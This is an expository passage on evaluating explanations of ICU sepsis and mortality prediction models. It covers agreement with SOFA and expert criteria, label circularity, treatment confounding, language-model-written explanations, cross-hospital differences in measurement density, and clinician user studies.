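### Why a sensible list is weak evidence

Most variables in an intensive-care record are there because doctors think they matter in serious illness. Five drawn at random from the PhysioNet 2019 data might be platelets, bicarbonate, temperature, respiratory rate and blood urea nitrogen, and a doctor could give a good reason why each might be important. A fair check of an explanation would show doctors its list of important variables and a random list, without telling them which was which.

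Implausible explanations are also hard to interpret. In *TRIAGE*, Jang, Chu and colleagues (2026) applied integrated gradients to STraTS, one of the event-based models in the removal tests. For a patient who died, a white cell count of 23.3 and a blood urea nitrogen of 98 to 99 mg/dL counted as favourable in the attributions, although both are far above normal. The attributions may be wrong, or they may accurately reflect a flaw in the model, if STraTS learned something odd from its training data.

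A model can be checked against medical knowledge once there is other evidence of which inputs it uses, as there is for the readable sepsis model of Lemaire and colleagues. Without that evidence, a medically plausible list of important inputs could be a faithful explanation of a good model or an unfaithful explanation of a bad one.

### Scoring agreement with SOFA

Yeo and colleagues measured how well explanations agree with medical knowledge, rather than relying on a reader's impression. They gave each measurement a severity equal to the SOFA points for its organ divided by 4, so a platelet count of 90 (two points) has a severity of 0.5. They then calculated how often an explanation ranks a measurement with nonzero severity above one with zero severity. This score is an AUROC, so a random ranking would score about 0.5. The table shows averages over three tasks and two databases.

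| Method | Transformer | Pretrained transformer | HyMaTE | BAT | STraTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Island autoencoder | 0.593 | 0.589 | 0.614 | 0.588 | 0.536 |
| TSR | 0.566 | 0.573 | 0.625 | 0.608 | 0.595 |
| WinIT | 0.578 | 0.611 | 0.611 | 0.565 | 0.621 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.545 | 0.549 | 0.596 | 0.584 | 0.577 |
| Attention weights | 0.570 | 0.539 | 0.554 | – | 0.551 |
| TimeSHAP | 0.512 | 0.517 | 0.516 | 0.519 | 0.513 |
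| Dynamask | 0.510 | 0.503 | 0.494 | 0.493 | 0.494 |

The best score is 0.625, while TimeSHAP and Dynamask score close to chance. WinIT agrees most closely with SOFA on two of the five models, although on both its score in the main removal test was less than half the leading method's. A hospital would therefore choose different explanation software depending on whether it judged by plausibility or faithfulness.

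A second comparison applied two explanation methods to the same model's predictions of MIMIC-III mortality. An ordinary sparse autoencoder did as well as the island version in the removal test, but its agreement with SOFA was 0.568, compared with 0.756 for the island version. Since both methods explained the same predictions, the extra plausibility must come from the explanation method.

Low agreement with SOFA isn't always a fault in an explanation, because SOFA is a narrow standard. It has no points for lactate, heart rate or temperature, so a method apparently gets no credit for ranking a lactate of 8 first. The comparison also gives credit for highlighting abnormal results even when the model predicts survival. Most patients survive, and a faithful explanation of a low predicted risk may well cite a normal coma score and good urine output.

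The scores behind these averages also vary widely between tasks. On the plain transformer, the island autoencoder scored 0.756 for death in MIMIC-III but only 0.312 for long stays in MIMIC-IV, where it tended to rank normal results above abnormal ones. On that second task, it did about as well as integrated gradients in the removal test. Yeo and colleagues describe agreement with SOFA as necessary but not sufficient for clinical plausibility. Calling it necessary is too strong, because a sensible explanation of a low-risk prediction could fail the SOFA test.

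### Scoring agreement with experts

*T-FIX* scores written explanations against a list of criteria for each task. For sepsis, one criterion is that age over 65 raises the risk of rapid progression and death. A language model splits the explanation into separate claims, discards those that the patient's record doesn't support, and compares the rest with the criteria. Each claim scores 1 for a complete match with its best criterion, 0.5 for a partial match and 0 for none. The final score is the average over all claims, with discarded claims counting as 0.

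The woman's alert would score high, at (1 + 1 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.83. "Lactate 3.8" and "age 67" each match a criterion completely, and "heart rate 118" probably matches one partly, since a fast pulse is only one part of the usual warning scores. The faithful explanation, "a lactate test took place; heart rate 118", might get two partial matches and score 0.5. This scoring can detect a claim that contradicts the chart, but it doesn't examine the calculation that produced the risk.

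Six leading language models as of January 2026, each tested with four prompt styles, scored between 0.300 and 0.562 on sepsis. Most scores in psychology and cosmology were above 0.63. Across the benchmark, more accurate models did not consistently give explanations closer to the experts' criteria.

The expert criteria are not fully independent of language models. OpenAI's o3 drafted each list from the literature, and the doctors left about 90% of the drafted criteria unchanged, possibly because they agreed with a good summary. Even so, explanations from a language model trained on the same literature would be more likely to match the criteria, whatever led to its prediction.

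### When the label contains the medical knowledge

Sepsis models have a further problem, because the definition of the outcome already contains medical knowledge. The argument runs as follows:

1. The Sepsis-3 label combines a rise in SOFA with orders for cultures and antibiotics.
2. Several SOFA components, including creatinine, platelets, bilirubin and blood pressure, are also inputs to the model.
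3. Training rewards the model for predicting the label, so the model will use those inputs if they help to reconstruct the rule.
4. A faithful explanation of such a model will list them.
5. Doctors will find the list convincing, because specialists chose those components as signs of organ failure.

A model that had learned little more than the scoring rule would therefore still produce medically sound explanations, so their plausibility is not evidence that it had learned anything about infection or the body's response to it. The overlap is greatest when the criteria for judging explanations also include the rule. The sepsis criteria in *T-FIX* include changes in SOFA and early clinical actions, so the same information can appear in the label, the inputs and the criteria.

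Defenders of early prediction can reply that their models use values from before onset, when patients do not yet meet the rule. This is partly right, because before onset in the PhysioNet 2019 data, patients have neither a two-point SOFA rise nor the cultures or antibiotics that count towards the label.

A patient may already have one of the two new SOFA points that the sepsis definition requires. Suppose each of the six organ systems has an independent 10% chance of gaining one point in the next 12 hours. A patient with no new points has an 11% chance of reaching the threshold, because at least two organs must worsen. A patient whose creatinine has just risen from 1.0 to 1.3 mg/dL already has one point, so only one of the other five organs must worsen, and her chance is 41%. Her risk of meeting the SOFA part of the definition is nearly four times as high, even though her other organs are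 no more likely to worsen. A model could learn this pattern from the scoring rule alone, and an explanation citing "creatinine 1.3, rising" would then look like a clinical insight when it only reflected how the points are counted.

Real organ failures aren't independent, and rising creatinine often does mean a patient is getting sicker. The calculation shows only that using earlier values doesn't remove the circularity. The reply also doesn't apply to models that label a whole stay as septic, because their inputs can include hours after onset. Even for a live alert, much of the measured accuracy can come from late predictions, as it did for the Epic model in Michigan.

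A developer could measure the problem by training a second model only on the SOFA points each patient has gained so far. If the two models raise the same alarms, the full model has probably learned little beyond the rule. If the full model gives earlier correct warnings that the SOFA model misses, the explanations of those warnings are the ones worth showing to doctors. Predicting death avoids most of this problem because the definition of death doesn't depend on a creatinine threshold.

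### A drug that raises the predicted risk

Even a faithful and plausible explanation describes an association, which readers can easily mistake for a cause. One pattern in Yeo and colleagues' dictionary combines slow capillary refill, raised lactate and phenylephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels. Patients with this pattern had 6.63 times the odds of death, so an explanation could list phenylephrine as a reason for a high predicted risk.

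Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients are in shock and all 200 receive the drug. Of these, 80 die, but 120 would have died without it. Of the 800 patients who don't need the drug, 72 die. The odds of death are then 6.7 times as high among treated patients, close to the published figure, although the drug saved 40 lives. A model that predicts a higher risk for patients on the drug is correct, and an attribution that links the higher prediction to the drug is faithful, but a doctor who stopped the drug to lower the risk would be making a serious mistake.

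The same dictionary has one pattern for ventilated patients with respiratory failure, who had 4.85 times the odds of death, and another for ventilated patients with good oxygen levels, who had 0.16 times the odds. The direction of the association between ventilation and death therefore depends on the patient's condition. Comparing explanations with SOFA can't detect when they confuse treatment with disease, because SOFA includes points for drugs such as norepinephrine. An explanation that highlights the drug is rated as if it had identified the disease.

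### Explanations written by language models

A language model can turn a list of attributions into a paragraph that reads like a doctor's note. Yeo and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to name the patterns in their dictionary, and four experienced clinicians rated 30 of the names. Their average ratings ranged from 4.07 to 4.40 out of 5. The clinicians saw the same variables and example patients as the language model, so their ratings show that the names suit the examples, but not whether the predictor uses the patterns in the way their names suggest.

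Claude then wrote two explanations for each of 50 mortality predictions, one using the five most important named patterns and the other using the 75 measurements that integrated gradients ranked highest. Clinicians and a second language model, GPT-4o, compared the two. The rows for clinicians show majority votes.

| Judge and question | Patterns preferred | Integrated gradients preferred | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
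| Clinicians: which reasons better in clinical concepts? | 39 | 4 | 7 |
| Clinicians: which is more useful for next steps? | 23 | 9 | 18 |
| Clinicians: which better matches the analysis supplied? | 4 | 4 | 42 |
| GPT-4o: clinical concepts | 33 | 15 | 2 |
| GPT-4o: clinical concepts, pattern names removed | 24 | 23 | 3 |
| GPT-4o: clinical concepts, attributions summarised first | 11 | 39 | 0 |

Removing the names eliminated nearly all of the patterns' lead. In the last row, a language model grouped the integrated-gradients measurements into concepts of its own, and the clinicians preferred that version by a wide margin. The predictor and its predictions were the same throughout, so the preference depended largely on how much a language model had already interpreted the evidence. The clinicians also agreed with one another on individual patients barely more often than expected by chance.

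In both versions, Claude received the predicted risk and the patient's full 48-hour record, and could have written a convincing account of a high risk from those alone. Yeo and colleagues acknowledge that a language model can use its medical knowledge to write fluent explanations from any source. A version based on 75 randomly chosen measurements would show how much the attributions contribute, but the published comparisons don't include one.

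TRIAGE connects the text to the prediction more closely. A small language model reads the patient's measurements, writes one argument for survival and another for death, and then gives a one-character answer. The risk is the probability it assigns to the character for death. Jang, Chu and colleagues chose this design because ordinary reasoning pushed the risk toward 0 or 1. When the larger model gpt-oss-120b reasoned before answering, its confidence was at least 0.9998 for all 3,228 patients.

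The arguments TRIAGE writes are part of its risk calculation, which is an advantage over adding an explanation afterwards. However, they don't show how the model weighs the arguments for the two outcomes, and that weighing determines the risk. The training examples came from stronger language models that were told to assume each outcome in turn and list only the evidence for it, so TRIAGE learned to argue for both outcomes for the same patient. Both arguments can be medically sound and true to the record, so their plausibility is a poor guide to which outcome the model will rate as more likely.

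Two clinicians rated explanations for 30 patients from the PhysioNet 2012 mortality data on a scale of 1 to 5. The last column gives each predictor's AUPRC, or average precision. Random guessing would score about 14%.

| Explanation | Correctness | Helpfulness | Overall rating | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, without task training | 4.60 | 4.73 | 4.68 | 49.3% |
| TRIAGE | 4.35 | 4.55 | 4.48 | 59.0% |
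| One-sided version of TRIAGE | 4.32 | 3.93 | 4.23 | 43.1% |
| STraTS with integrated gradients, as text | 3.43 | 2.48 | 3.07 | 57.4% |

The clinicians rated GPT-5.1's explanations highest, although it predicted much less accurately than TRIAGE or STraTS. They rated the attributions for STraTS, the second most accurate predictor, lowest. With two raters and 30 patients, the small gap between GPT-5.1 and TRIAGE is uncertain, and GPT-5.1's lead in helpfulness came from only one rater. The low rating for the attributions is clearer, and it probably reflects their form, since they list measurements without showing how they are connected.

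Jang, Chu and colleagues also tested faithfulness by deleting the measurements cited in the case for the predicted outcome and running TRIAGE again. The more cited measurements they deleted, the less the new predictions agreed with the original ones, whereas deleting the same number of random measurements changed little. This is good evidence that the cited measurements matter to the model, but weaker evidence that the text describes the model's own reasoning, because almost any competent predictor would change its answer after losing only the evidence for the predicted outcome. A stricter control would delete the measurements that GPT-5.1 cited for the same patient and check whether TRIAGE's predictions changed less.

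A language-model judge found that 1.3% of 1,000 explanations referred to a variable or value that wasn't in the record. In one of them, TRIAGE counted "not elevated" troponin as a sign of survival, although the patient's record had no troponin result. A doctor reading that sentence would assume that someone had done the test.

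## What happens to explanations in another hospital

Hospitals often install risk models trained on another hospital's patients. Nearly every test of explanations described so far used patients from the same database as the training records. A new hospital has different patients, and different habits and software determine which measurements get recorded. These recording differences can change an explanation even if the model and the patient's condition stay the same.

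### How measurement density differs

*Peeking into a black box* applied the MIMIC-III mortality benchmark to Stanford's hospital records and counted how many of the first 48 hours had a value for each variable.

| Variable | Hours with a value, Boston | Hours with a value, Stanford |
|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | 92.4% | 95.4% |
| Respiratory rate | 91.0% | 79.3% |
| Mean arterial pressure | 90.0% | 42.0% |
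| Temperature | 32.6% | 41.7% |
| Glasgow Coma Scale, eye opening | 30.9% | 14.1% |
| Glucose | 26.0% | 31.6% |
| Blood pH | 13.1% | 16.3% |
| Weight | 3.1% | 94.3% |
| Height | 0.4% | 89.4% |

Stanford's weight figure almost certainly comes from software that repeats a stored value, because nobody weighs an intensive-care patient every hour. In Boston, a "weight measured" flag would mean that someone weighed the patient, but at Stanford it would mean almost nothing. Averages can also hide differences between patients. Stanford averages more glucose readings per stay than Boston, yet 9.8% of its stays have none, compared with 0.1% in Boston.

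Reyna and colleagues plotted the density of all 34 vital signs and laboratory values for the PhysioNet 2019 hospitals. Most vital signs have a new value every hour, most laboratory tests have one every day, and most variables have similar distributions across the hospitals. One extreme difference between the two public hospitals is that only the Atlanta records contain exhaled carbon dioxide. Singh, Sato and Ohkuma (2021) dropped the variable for that reason in *On Missingness Features in Machine Learning Models for Critical Care*. The most important summary in the sepsis model of Lemaire and colleagues uses exhaled carbon dioxide, so the model would have no value for that summary in the Boston files.

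Two hospitals can order one test at very different rates and another at nearly the same rate. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (2020) describes a sepsis study in which lactate was missing for 89% of patients at one hospital and 77% at another, so the second hospital tested about twice as large a share of its patients. White blood cell counts were missing for 27% and 28%, respectively. Sepsis was somewhat more common at the second hospital (2.8% against 2.1%), but that probably explains only part of the extra lactate testing.

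The large databases also differ in which measurements are missing. Among pneumonia patients in *Predicting Mortality Risk in Viral and Unspecified Pneumonia* (2020), Glasgow Coma Scale scores were missing for 27% in eICU and 1.6% in MIMIC. Temperature was missing for 0.6% in eICU and 18.2% in MIMIC. For HiRID, the Swiss database, *IGNITE* (2024) reports that heart rate is missing in 1.4% of samples and core temperature in 78%. Blood pressure from an arterial catheter is missing in 11%, and blood pressure from a cuff in 90%. A model trained on HiRID would therefore learn about blood pressure mostly from catheter readings, which patients in another unit may not have.

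In *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025) combined nine databases from three continents, with about 400,000 patients. They singled out three databases as especially unlike the rest. One covers 12 hospitals around Chicago and has a lower data density than the others. The other two are from China, including one for children, and have very few readings of mean arterial pressure.

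### How well the predictions survive

A faithful explanation is little help if the alert is wrong, and predictions often get worse when a model is used at another hospital. Reyna and Clifford (2020), in *Voting of predictive models for clinical outcomes*, list the PhysioNet 2019 scores by hospital, including a third hospital whose records no team had seen. The winning team scored 0.433 in Boston, 0.434 in Atlanta and −0.123 at the third hospital, where the next four teams scored between −0.042 and −0.156. All five did worse there than a program that never raises an alarm, which scores 0 under the competition's rule.

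Reyna and colleagues found that entries that had learned one hospital's data-collection habits did especially badly in another hospital. Singh and colleagues add that entries with elaborate measurement flags lost more performance than those with simple flags or none. The teams' models differed in many other ways, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

Some of the loss may come from the alarm threshold. The competition scored yes-or-no answers, so a model that ranked patients well but overestimated everyone's risk would have raised too many alarms and lost points. This would fit the rank correlation that Reyna and colleagues found between AUROC and the competition score, which was 0.79 in Boston and 0.84 in Atlanta but only 0.05 at the hidden hospital.

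The entries' predictions were also unusually similar at the hidden hospital, because many methods made the same errors. If several models flag the same patient there and their explanations agree, that agreement isn't good evidence that the alert is right.

A model doesn't always perform worse in another hospital. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) found no gap in performance between the two public PhysioNet hospitals for well-tuned standard models. But larger studies across countries usually find that performance drops. Moor, Bennet and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Sepsis in Multi-Site, Multi-National Intensive Care Cohorts Using Deep Learning*, trained sepsis models on four databases from the United States, Switzerland and the Netherlands and tested them on one another's patients. Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues (2023), in *From Single-Hospital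 to Multi-Centre Applications*, did the same for death, kidney injury and sepsis. *Development and Validation of a Dynamic Real-Time Risk Prediction Model* (2025) trained mortality models on MIMIC-IV and eICU and tested each on the other database, and *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* applied a MIMIC-IV sepsis model to 40,132 admissions in Berlin.

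| Outcome | Training data | AUROC at home | New data | AUROC there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | Four databases, one model each | 0.847 | Each database, scored by the other three models | 0.761 |
| Sepsis | MIMIC-IV | 0.84 | Berlin | 0.67 |
| Sepsis | eICU | 0.749 | MIMIC-IV | 0.769 |
| Death | MIMIC-III | 0.861 | Stanford | 0.827 |
| Death | MIMIC-IV and eICU, one model each | Above 0.91 | The other database | 0.813 and 0.761 |

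In the four-database study, with the threshold set to catch 80% of sepsis cases, the share of flagged patients who developed sepsis fell from 39% to 29%. The median warning time fell from 3.7 hours to 1.8.

The eICU sepsis model scores higher in Boston only because sepsis is easier to predict there. A model trained on the Boston data (MIMIC-IV) scored 0.824, which is 0.055 higher than the eICU model. Rockenschaub and colleagues recommend always reporting this comparison with a locally trained model. At Stanford, a retrained model scored 0.872, so the transferred model fell short by 0.045, not the 0.034 implied by the table.

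The Berlin result is the most relevant to explanations because that model had a measurement flag for every input. The Berlin researchers note that such flags may encode one site's practice. But the definition of sepsis also changed between hospitals, because the Berlin label relies on antibiotics alone to identify suspected infection. Moor and colleagues applied both definitions of suspected infection to the same MIMIC-III patients and got a Jaccard index of only 0.69. Some of the fall from 0.84 to 0.67 therefore probably comes from testing the model on a label it was not trained to predict.

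### The same lactate test in two hospitals

Even if a model's accuracy survived the move perfectly, its explanations could change. In a linear model with independent inputs, marginal Shapley credits depend on each input's average, and a measurement flag's average is the share of hours in which staff measured the variable:

credit = weight × (flag − local share)

The lactate flag in the toy model has a weight of 1.0. Suppose the flag equals 1 during 10% of hours at one hospital and 60% at another.

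| Patient | Credit where 10% have a test | Credit where 60% have a test |
|---|---|---|
| Tested | +0.9 | +0.4 |
| Not tested | −0.1 | −0.6 |

The woman with a heart rate of 118 and one lactate test has a risk of 0.31 in either hospital. If the average heart rate is 88 in both, her heart rate contributes 0.02 × (118 − 88) = +0.6. The alert lists the lactate test first and her heart rate second where tests are rare, and reverses the order where they are common. The man in the next bed has the same heart rate but no lactate test. His missing test contributes −0.1 where tests are rare, which is barely worth listing. Where they are common, it contributes −0.6 and cancels the contribution from his heart rate.

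Published measurement densities suggest that the effect ranges from small to large. With the lactate figures from the two-hospital sepsis study, a lactate test would have an attribution of +0.89 at one hospital and +0.77 at the other. A flag of the same weight for mean arterial pressure would have an attribution of +0.10 in Boston and +0.58 at Stanford. Inputs in real models are correlated and their effects are seldom linear, so a developer would have to calculate the change for each model.

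### Whose average to use

A good reason to use local patients as the reference is that a doctor who opens an alert wants to know what sets this patient apart from others on the unit. Having had a lactate test doesn't distinguish a patient where most patients get one. If the software kept the training hospital's average as the reference, "lactate test, +0.9" would appear on a large share of alerts, and staff would learn to skip it.

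But a local average can hide a fault in the model. The toy model learned its weight of 1.0 where a lactate test usually meant that someone was worried. If the new hospital runs lactate as part of a routine panel, being tested indicates little about the patient, but the model still adds 1.0 to the score. With an alert threshold of 0.25, a tested patient triggers an alert at a heart rate of 104, while an untested one would need 154. Measured against the local average, the credit for being tested falls from +0.9 to +0.4, so the model appears to rely on the test less at the new hospital, even though that reliance does more harm there.

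Using the training hospital's average as the reference would reveal the problem. The average patient at the new hospital would have a credit of 0.6 − 0.1 = +0.5 for lactate testing, when the average should be zero. Developers should therefore monitor a transferred model against the training reference, regardless of what the alert shows.

For the alert, directly comparing having the test with not having it seems better than using either average. In the toy model, this comparison gives +1.0 in both hospitals. The stepwise explanation suggested earlier works this way, adding the test first and then its result. It still needs a typical result for the middle step, and someone has to decide which patients to base it on.

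The software often determines which hospital's averages serve as the baseline for an explanation, without anyone noticing. The mortality models exchanged between MIMIC-IV and eICU were explained with integrated gradients, using a baseline that set every continuous measurement to its average. That average is the mean the software subtracts when it standardises a record. If the new hospital substitutes its own means, the predictions change as well. With a standard deviation of 1, a lactate of 3.8 is two standard deviations above a mean of 1.8 but only one above a mean of 2.8, so the model would treat the same result as less abnormal.

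### Explanations that researchers have followed

Very few studies have checked what happens to explanations when a model is used in another hospital. The most direct evidence comes from Yeo and colleagues, who trained a transformer to predict death on MIMIC-III and applied it, without retraining, to MIMIC-IV patients admitted from 2014 onwards. They then repeated their nearest-value removal test and their comparison with SOFA.

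| Method | Removal test, MIMIC-III | Removal test, MIMIC-IV | SOFA agreement, MIMIC-III | SOFA agreement, MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Island autoencoder | 0.149 | 0.130 | 0.756 | 0.756 |
| Attention weights | 0.100 | 0.097 | 0.616 | 0.631 |
| TSR | 0.088 | 0.046 | 0.593 | 0.587 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.086 | 0.045 | 0.567 | 0.552 |

The scores of integrated gradients and TSR fell by almost half, while those of attention weights barely changed. The model's AUROC was 0.861 before the move and 0.864 after it, so a hospital that checked only accuracy would have missed the drop. Checking plausibility wouldn't have revealed it either, because agreement with SOFA stayed almost the same for every method.

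The cause of the fall is unclear. More closely spaced readings in later patients seem an unlikely cause. They would put each substitute nearer to the value it replaced, so the test would produce smaller changes, but this should have lowered the score for attention weights too. Both methods whose scores fell use gradients, so the problem may lie in how the model's gradients behave on the newer records. The hospital's switch to a different intensive-care record system in 2008, which Londschien and colleagues describe, may also have contributed. MIMIC-III contains patients from both systems, and the later patients come from after the switch.

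This was a mild test because it used one model, one task and patients from a single Boston hospital. Moving the model to another city could degrade the explanations more, or affect different methods.

Moor and colleagues come closest to comparing feature rankings between hospitals. They calculated Shapley values for each database, and mean arterial pressure and heart rate contributed most overall. The leading variables affected the predicted risk largely as doctors would expect in eICU, but less so in the Amsterdam data. This judgement rests on comparing plots by eye. They also trained a separate model on each database, so differences between the plots may come from the models as well as the patients.

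The main plots also leave out the measurement flags and measurement counts, because Moor and colleagues wanted to focus on physiology, so the comparison lacks the inputs most likely to differ between hospitals. Yet when they tested each type of input separately, they found that the sampling of laboratory tests carried relevant information. The stable top-ten rankings that Taparugssanagorn and colleagues found on PhysioNet 2019 don't make up for this omission, because that team retrained its networks for each split.

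Researchers could test how measurement density affects explanations by deleting just over half of the blood pressure readings from the Boston records, to match Stanford's density, and running the same model and explanation software on both versions. The patients would be equally ill in both, so any change in the explanations would come from density. Deleting readings at random would be easier, but deleting mostly those that staff take when a patient looks well would be more realistic. Nobody seems to have published this experiment. The earlier experiments on Shapley values and missing cells are similar, but in those the model could change along with the data.

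### What a hospital can do about it

**Recalibration** adjusts a model's risks to match local outcomes, and many transferred models need it. Rockenschaub and colleagues found that models trained on several databases often overestimated risk in a new one. At Stanford, the average predicted risk of death was too low, at 7.0% when 10.2% of patients died.

Recalibration does very little to correct explanations. Suppose the high-testing hospital subtracts 0.5 from every score in the toy model to offset the extra lactate tests. The woman's risk falls from 0.31 to 0.21 and her alert disappears, but a lactate test still adds 1.0 to the score and every credit stays the same. If recalibration also stretches or shrinks the score, all the credits change by the same factor and keep their order. The explanations could therefore still reflect another hospital's testing habits even when the risks are right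 on average.

**Training on several hospitals** deals with the cause more directly, because a habit that predicts sepsis in only one hospital is less useful to the model. In tests by Rockenschaub and colleagues, models trained on three databases usually did about as well on the fourth as the best model trained on a single database. This helps because a hospital can't know in advance which single database would suit it best. Five algorithms designed to improve transfer added no consistent benefit. One of them raised the AUROC for kidney injury in HiRID from 0.683 to 0.754 but lowered it in each of the other three databases.

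Moor and colleagues combined models differently, taking the highest score from several models at each hour. Retraining one model on the pooled data did no better. But using the maximum makes explanation awkward, because the reasons have to come from whichever model scored highest, and that model can change from one hour to the next without any change in the patient.

Londschien and colleagues had more success with anchor regression, which adds a penalty for each training hospital to the usual squared errors:

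penalty = (γ − 1) × n × (average error)²

n is the number of observations from that hospital, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose two hospitals have equally ill patients, but the lactate flag is 1 in 10% of hours at one and 60% at the other. A weight of 1.0 on the flag makes their average scores differ by 0.5, so the model can't be right on average in both. The penalty makes that costly and pushes the weight down. A version built from decision trees works on the same principle. Both improved predictions in new databases, most of all in those least like the training data. Explanations should then depend less on local habits too, though that remains to be tested.

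How much a hospital should rely on outside data depends on how many local patients it has. Londschien and colleagues found that an outside model works best unchanged when there are very few local patients, and that refitting it to local data works better when there are more. With enough local patients, a purely local model does as well as the refitted one. Refitting produces a different model, so the developer has to repeat any tests of its explanations. Local training also does not settle which imputation method to use. Siddappa and colleagues found broadly the same disagreement over which patients to flag within each of the two PhysioNet hospitals as in the pooled data.

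Singh and colleagues trained recurrent networks on the Boston half of PhysioNet 2019 and tested them on the Atlanta half. They report that dropping the measurement flags only slightly worsens the performance of an hourly alarm.

| Task | AUROC with flags | AUROC without flags |
|---|---|---|
| Did this stay include sepsis? | 0.907 | 0.889 |
| Is sepsis near, asked every hour? | 0.757 | 0.766 |

The hourly difference is within the margin of error. Flags led to earlier detection, but also to more false alarms. They did help classify whole stays, even in a different hospital, which counts against the idea that flags never transfer. However, in both hospitals nearly all patients who remained after three days were septic, and the flags may have helped the network recognise long stays. That pattern would hold in both hospitals but would be useless for an early warning.

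Leaving out the flags looks like the better default for a bedside alert. Removing the care-intensity features caused a much larger loss in eICU, which is a reason to test this at each hospital first. Leaving out the flags also doesn't remove the problem completely, because a model can still infer from filled-in medians which tests were not done.

**Warnings about sparse inputs** would at least tell the doctor when an explanation rests on old or missing data. Kim and Park (2026), in *ReTAMamba*, built a model that already calculates something suitable. It gives each input a reliability weight, which is 1 if staff measured the variable at that time and otherwise

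reliability = exp(−λ × time since the last measurement)

The model learns a separate λ for each variable. If λ for lactate were 0.1 per hour, a six-hour-old result would have a reliability of 0.55 and a day-old one 0.09. The alert could print the reliability beside "lactate 3.8", so a doctor could see when a high credit rests on an old result.

Low reliability doesn't show whether a patient's record is unusual for the hospital, and a warning threshold chosen at another hospital could make the warnings useless. If a developer in Boston sets a warning to appear when a patient has fewer than half the usual number of blood pressure readings, the typical Stanford patient would trigger it, because Boston records a pressure in 90% of hours and Stanford in 42%. Before the model goes live at Stanford, the developer needs to compare the two hospitals' recording densities and decide whether the model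 can be used despite the difference, and only then set a threshold for individual patients from local records.

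## Experiments with clinicians

A faithful explanation that still holds in a new hospital benefits patients only if it helps the clinician who reads it. Researchers study this by giving clinicians patient records with predictions and explanations. They measure four outcomes that are easy to confuse: whether clinicians like the explanation, understand the model better, trust the model more, and make better decisions.

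The alert about the woman with a predicted risk of 0.31 shows how a doctor could like an explanation and still misunderstand the model or choose the wrong treatment. Her doctor may like the alert's short list of reasons. To test understanding, a researcher could ask what the risk would have been with a healthy lactate of 1.0. Most doctors who had read the alert would expect a lower risk, although the toy model does not use the lactate value. The doctor may also trust the prediction more because the reasons sound sensible, which is an improvement only if the prediction is right. A doctor who likes the alert, feels well informed and trusts the model may still give antibiotics to a patient with no infection.

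The main experiments covered deterioration on ordinary wards, hospital admission, the diagnosis of respiratory failure, and the treatment of patients who already had sepsis, but none tested explanations of sepsis predictions.

### What clinicians say about explanations

The task closest to a sepsis alarm comes from Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*. They surveyed 21 nurses, 17 physicians and one person who gave no role, at two US university health systems. A neural network read each patient's measurements over time and predicted death or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours. The clinicians saw five synthetic patients, each with three explanations in random order:

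- an attribution, which used integrated gradients to score each measurement;
- a counterfactual, which replaced as few variables as possible with another patient's values until the risk left the top 5%;
- a rule, which listed conditions that would probably keep the risk in the top 5% whatever the other values were, such as a heart rate above 92 and a respiratory rate above 20.

Before seeing any explanation, the clinicians ranked the five variables that best showed the patient was in danger. They could revise the ranking after each explanation. They also rated their agreement with statements about trust and understanding, from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). The table shows the average ratings.

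| Measure | Attribution | Counterfactual | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It increased my trust in the prediction" | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| "It increased my understanding of the model" | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| "I understood the explanation" | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Variables ranked differently afterwards | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

Attributions came first on every measure, but their lead in the ratings was only about 0.2 points after adjustment for the case, the order and the participant. When the clinicians rated each type again at the end of the survey, the differences in trust and understanding were no longer significant. Their written comments favored attributions more clearly, with 15 of 24 positive, compared with 4 of 23 on counterfactuals and 5 of 25 on rules. This preference may depend on the audience and the format. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*,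 a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 118 non-experts rated counterfactual images above two attribution methods for understanding, trust and satisfaction.

Brown and colleagues acknowledge that they measured trust and understanding by self-report. They did not test whether the clinicians could predict what the model would do. The rankings record behaviour, but they show only that opinions changed, by less than one variable out of five on average, not that the opinions improved. The patient table showed only 13 of the model's 55 variables, chosen because at least one explanation used them, so clinicians had little chance to object that the model had overlooked something.

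The reported rise in trust is hard to interpret because all five patients were at high risk. The survey contained no false alarms, so it couldn't show whether an explanation lowers clinicians' trust in one. Brown and colleagues write that explanations can improve decision-making, but they didn't ask clinicians to make any treatment decisions.

In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2023) compared predictions with and without explanations and found less enthusiasm. Their 23 participants decided whether to admit or discharge ten artificial patients with both cancer and COVID-19. For the first five, a tool called CORONET gave a recommendation and a severity score. For the other five, it added a plot of earlier patients' scores and outcomes, and a bar chart of SHAP values.

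The additions did not significantly change ratings of trust, satisfaction or understanding. Individual responses varied, with 34% of participants becoming more satisfied with the tool and 23% less satisfied. Most participants (57%) reported no change in their understanding of when and why the tool gave wrong advice, and 17% reported understanding less. The result closest to a benefit was in cases where participants felt unsure, where 52% found the explained version more helpful and 22% found it less helpful (p = 0.056). With only 23 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

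Brown and colleagues asked clinicians directly whether an explanation had increased their trust, which encourages them to say yes. Wysocki and colleagues instead asked for the same ratings twice and compared them. This is a better test of a change in attitude, although it still relies on self-report.

### Decisions with a known right answer

Wysocki and colleagues also compared participants' decisions with the correct decision for each patient, as agreed by two experienced oncologists. They deliberately included two cases in which CORONET wrongly recommended discharge, because it considers only the severity of COVID-19 and these patients needed admission because of their cancer treatment. When the tool was right, about 88% of participants chose correctly. When it was wrong, 35% overruled it in the case without an explanation and 52% in the case with one.

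That difference is four people, and the two cases involved different patients, so it is very weak evidence that the explanation helped. Nearly half of the participants still sent home a patient who needed to be admitted. They could hardly have learned of the problem directly from the bar chart, because it listed the tool's inputs and the problem wasn't among them. A sentence such as "This score does not account for complications of chemotherapy" might have helped more.

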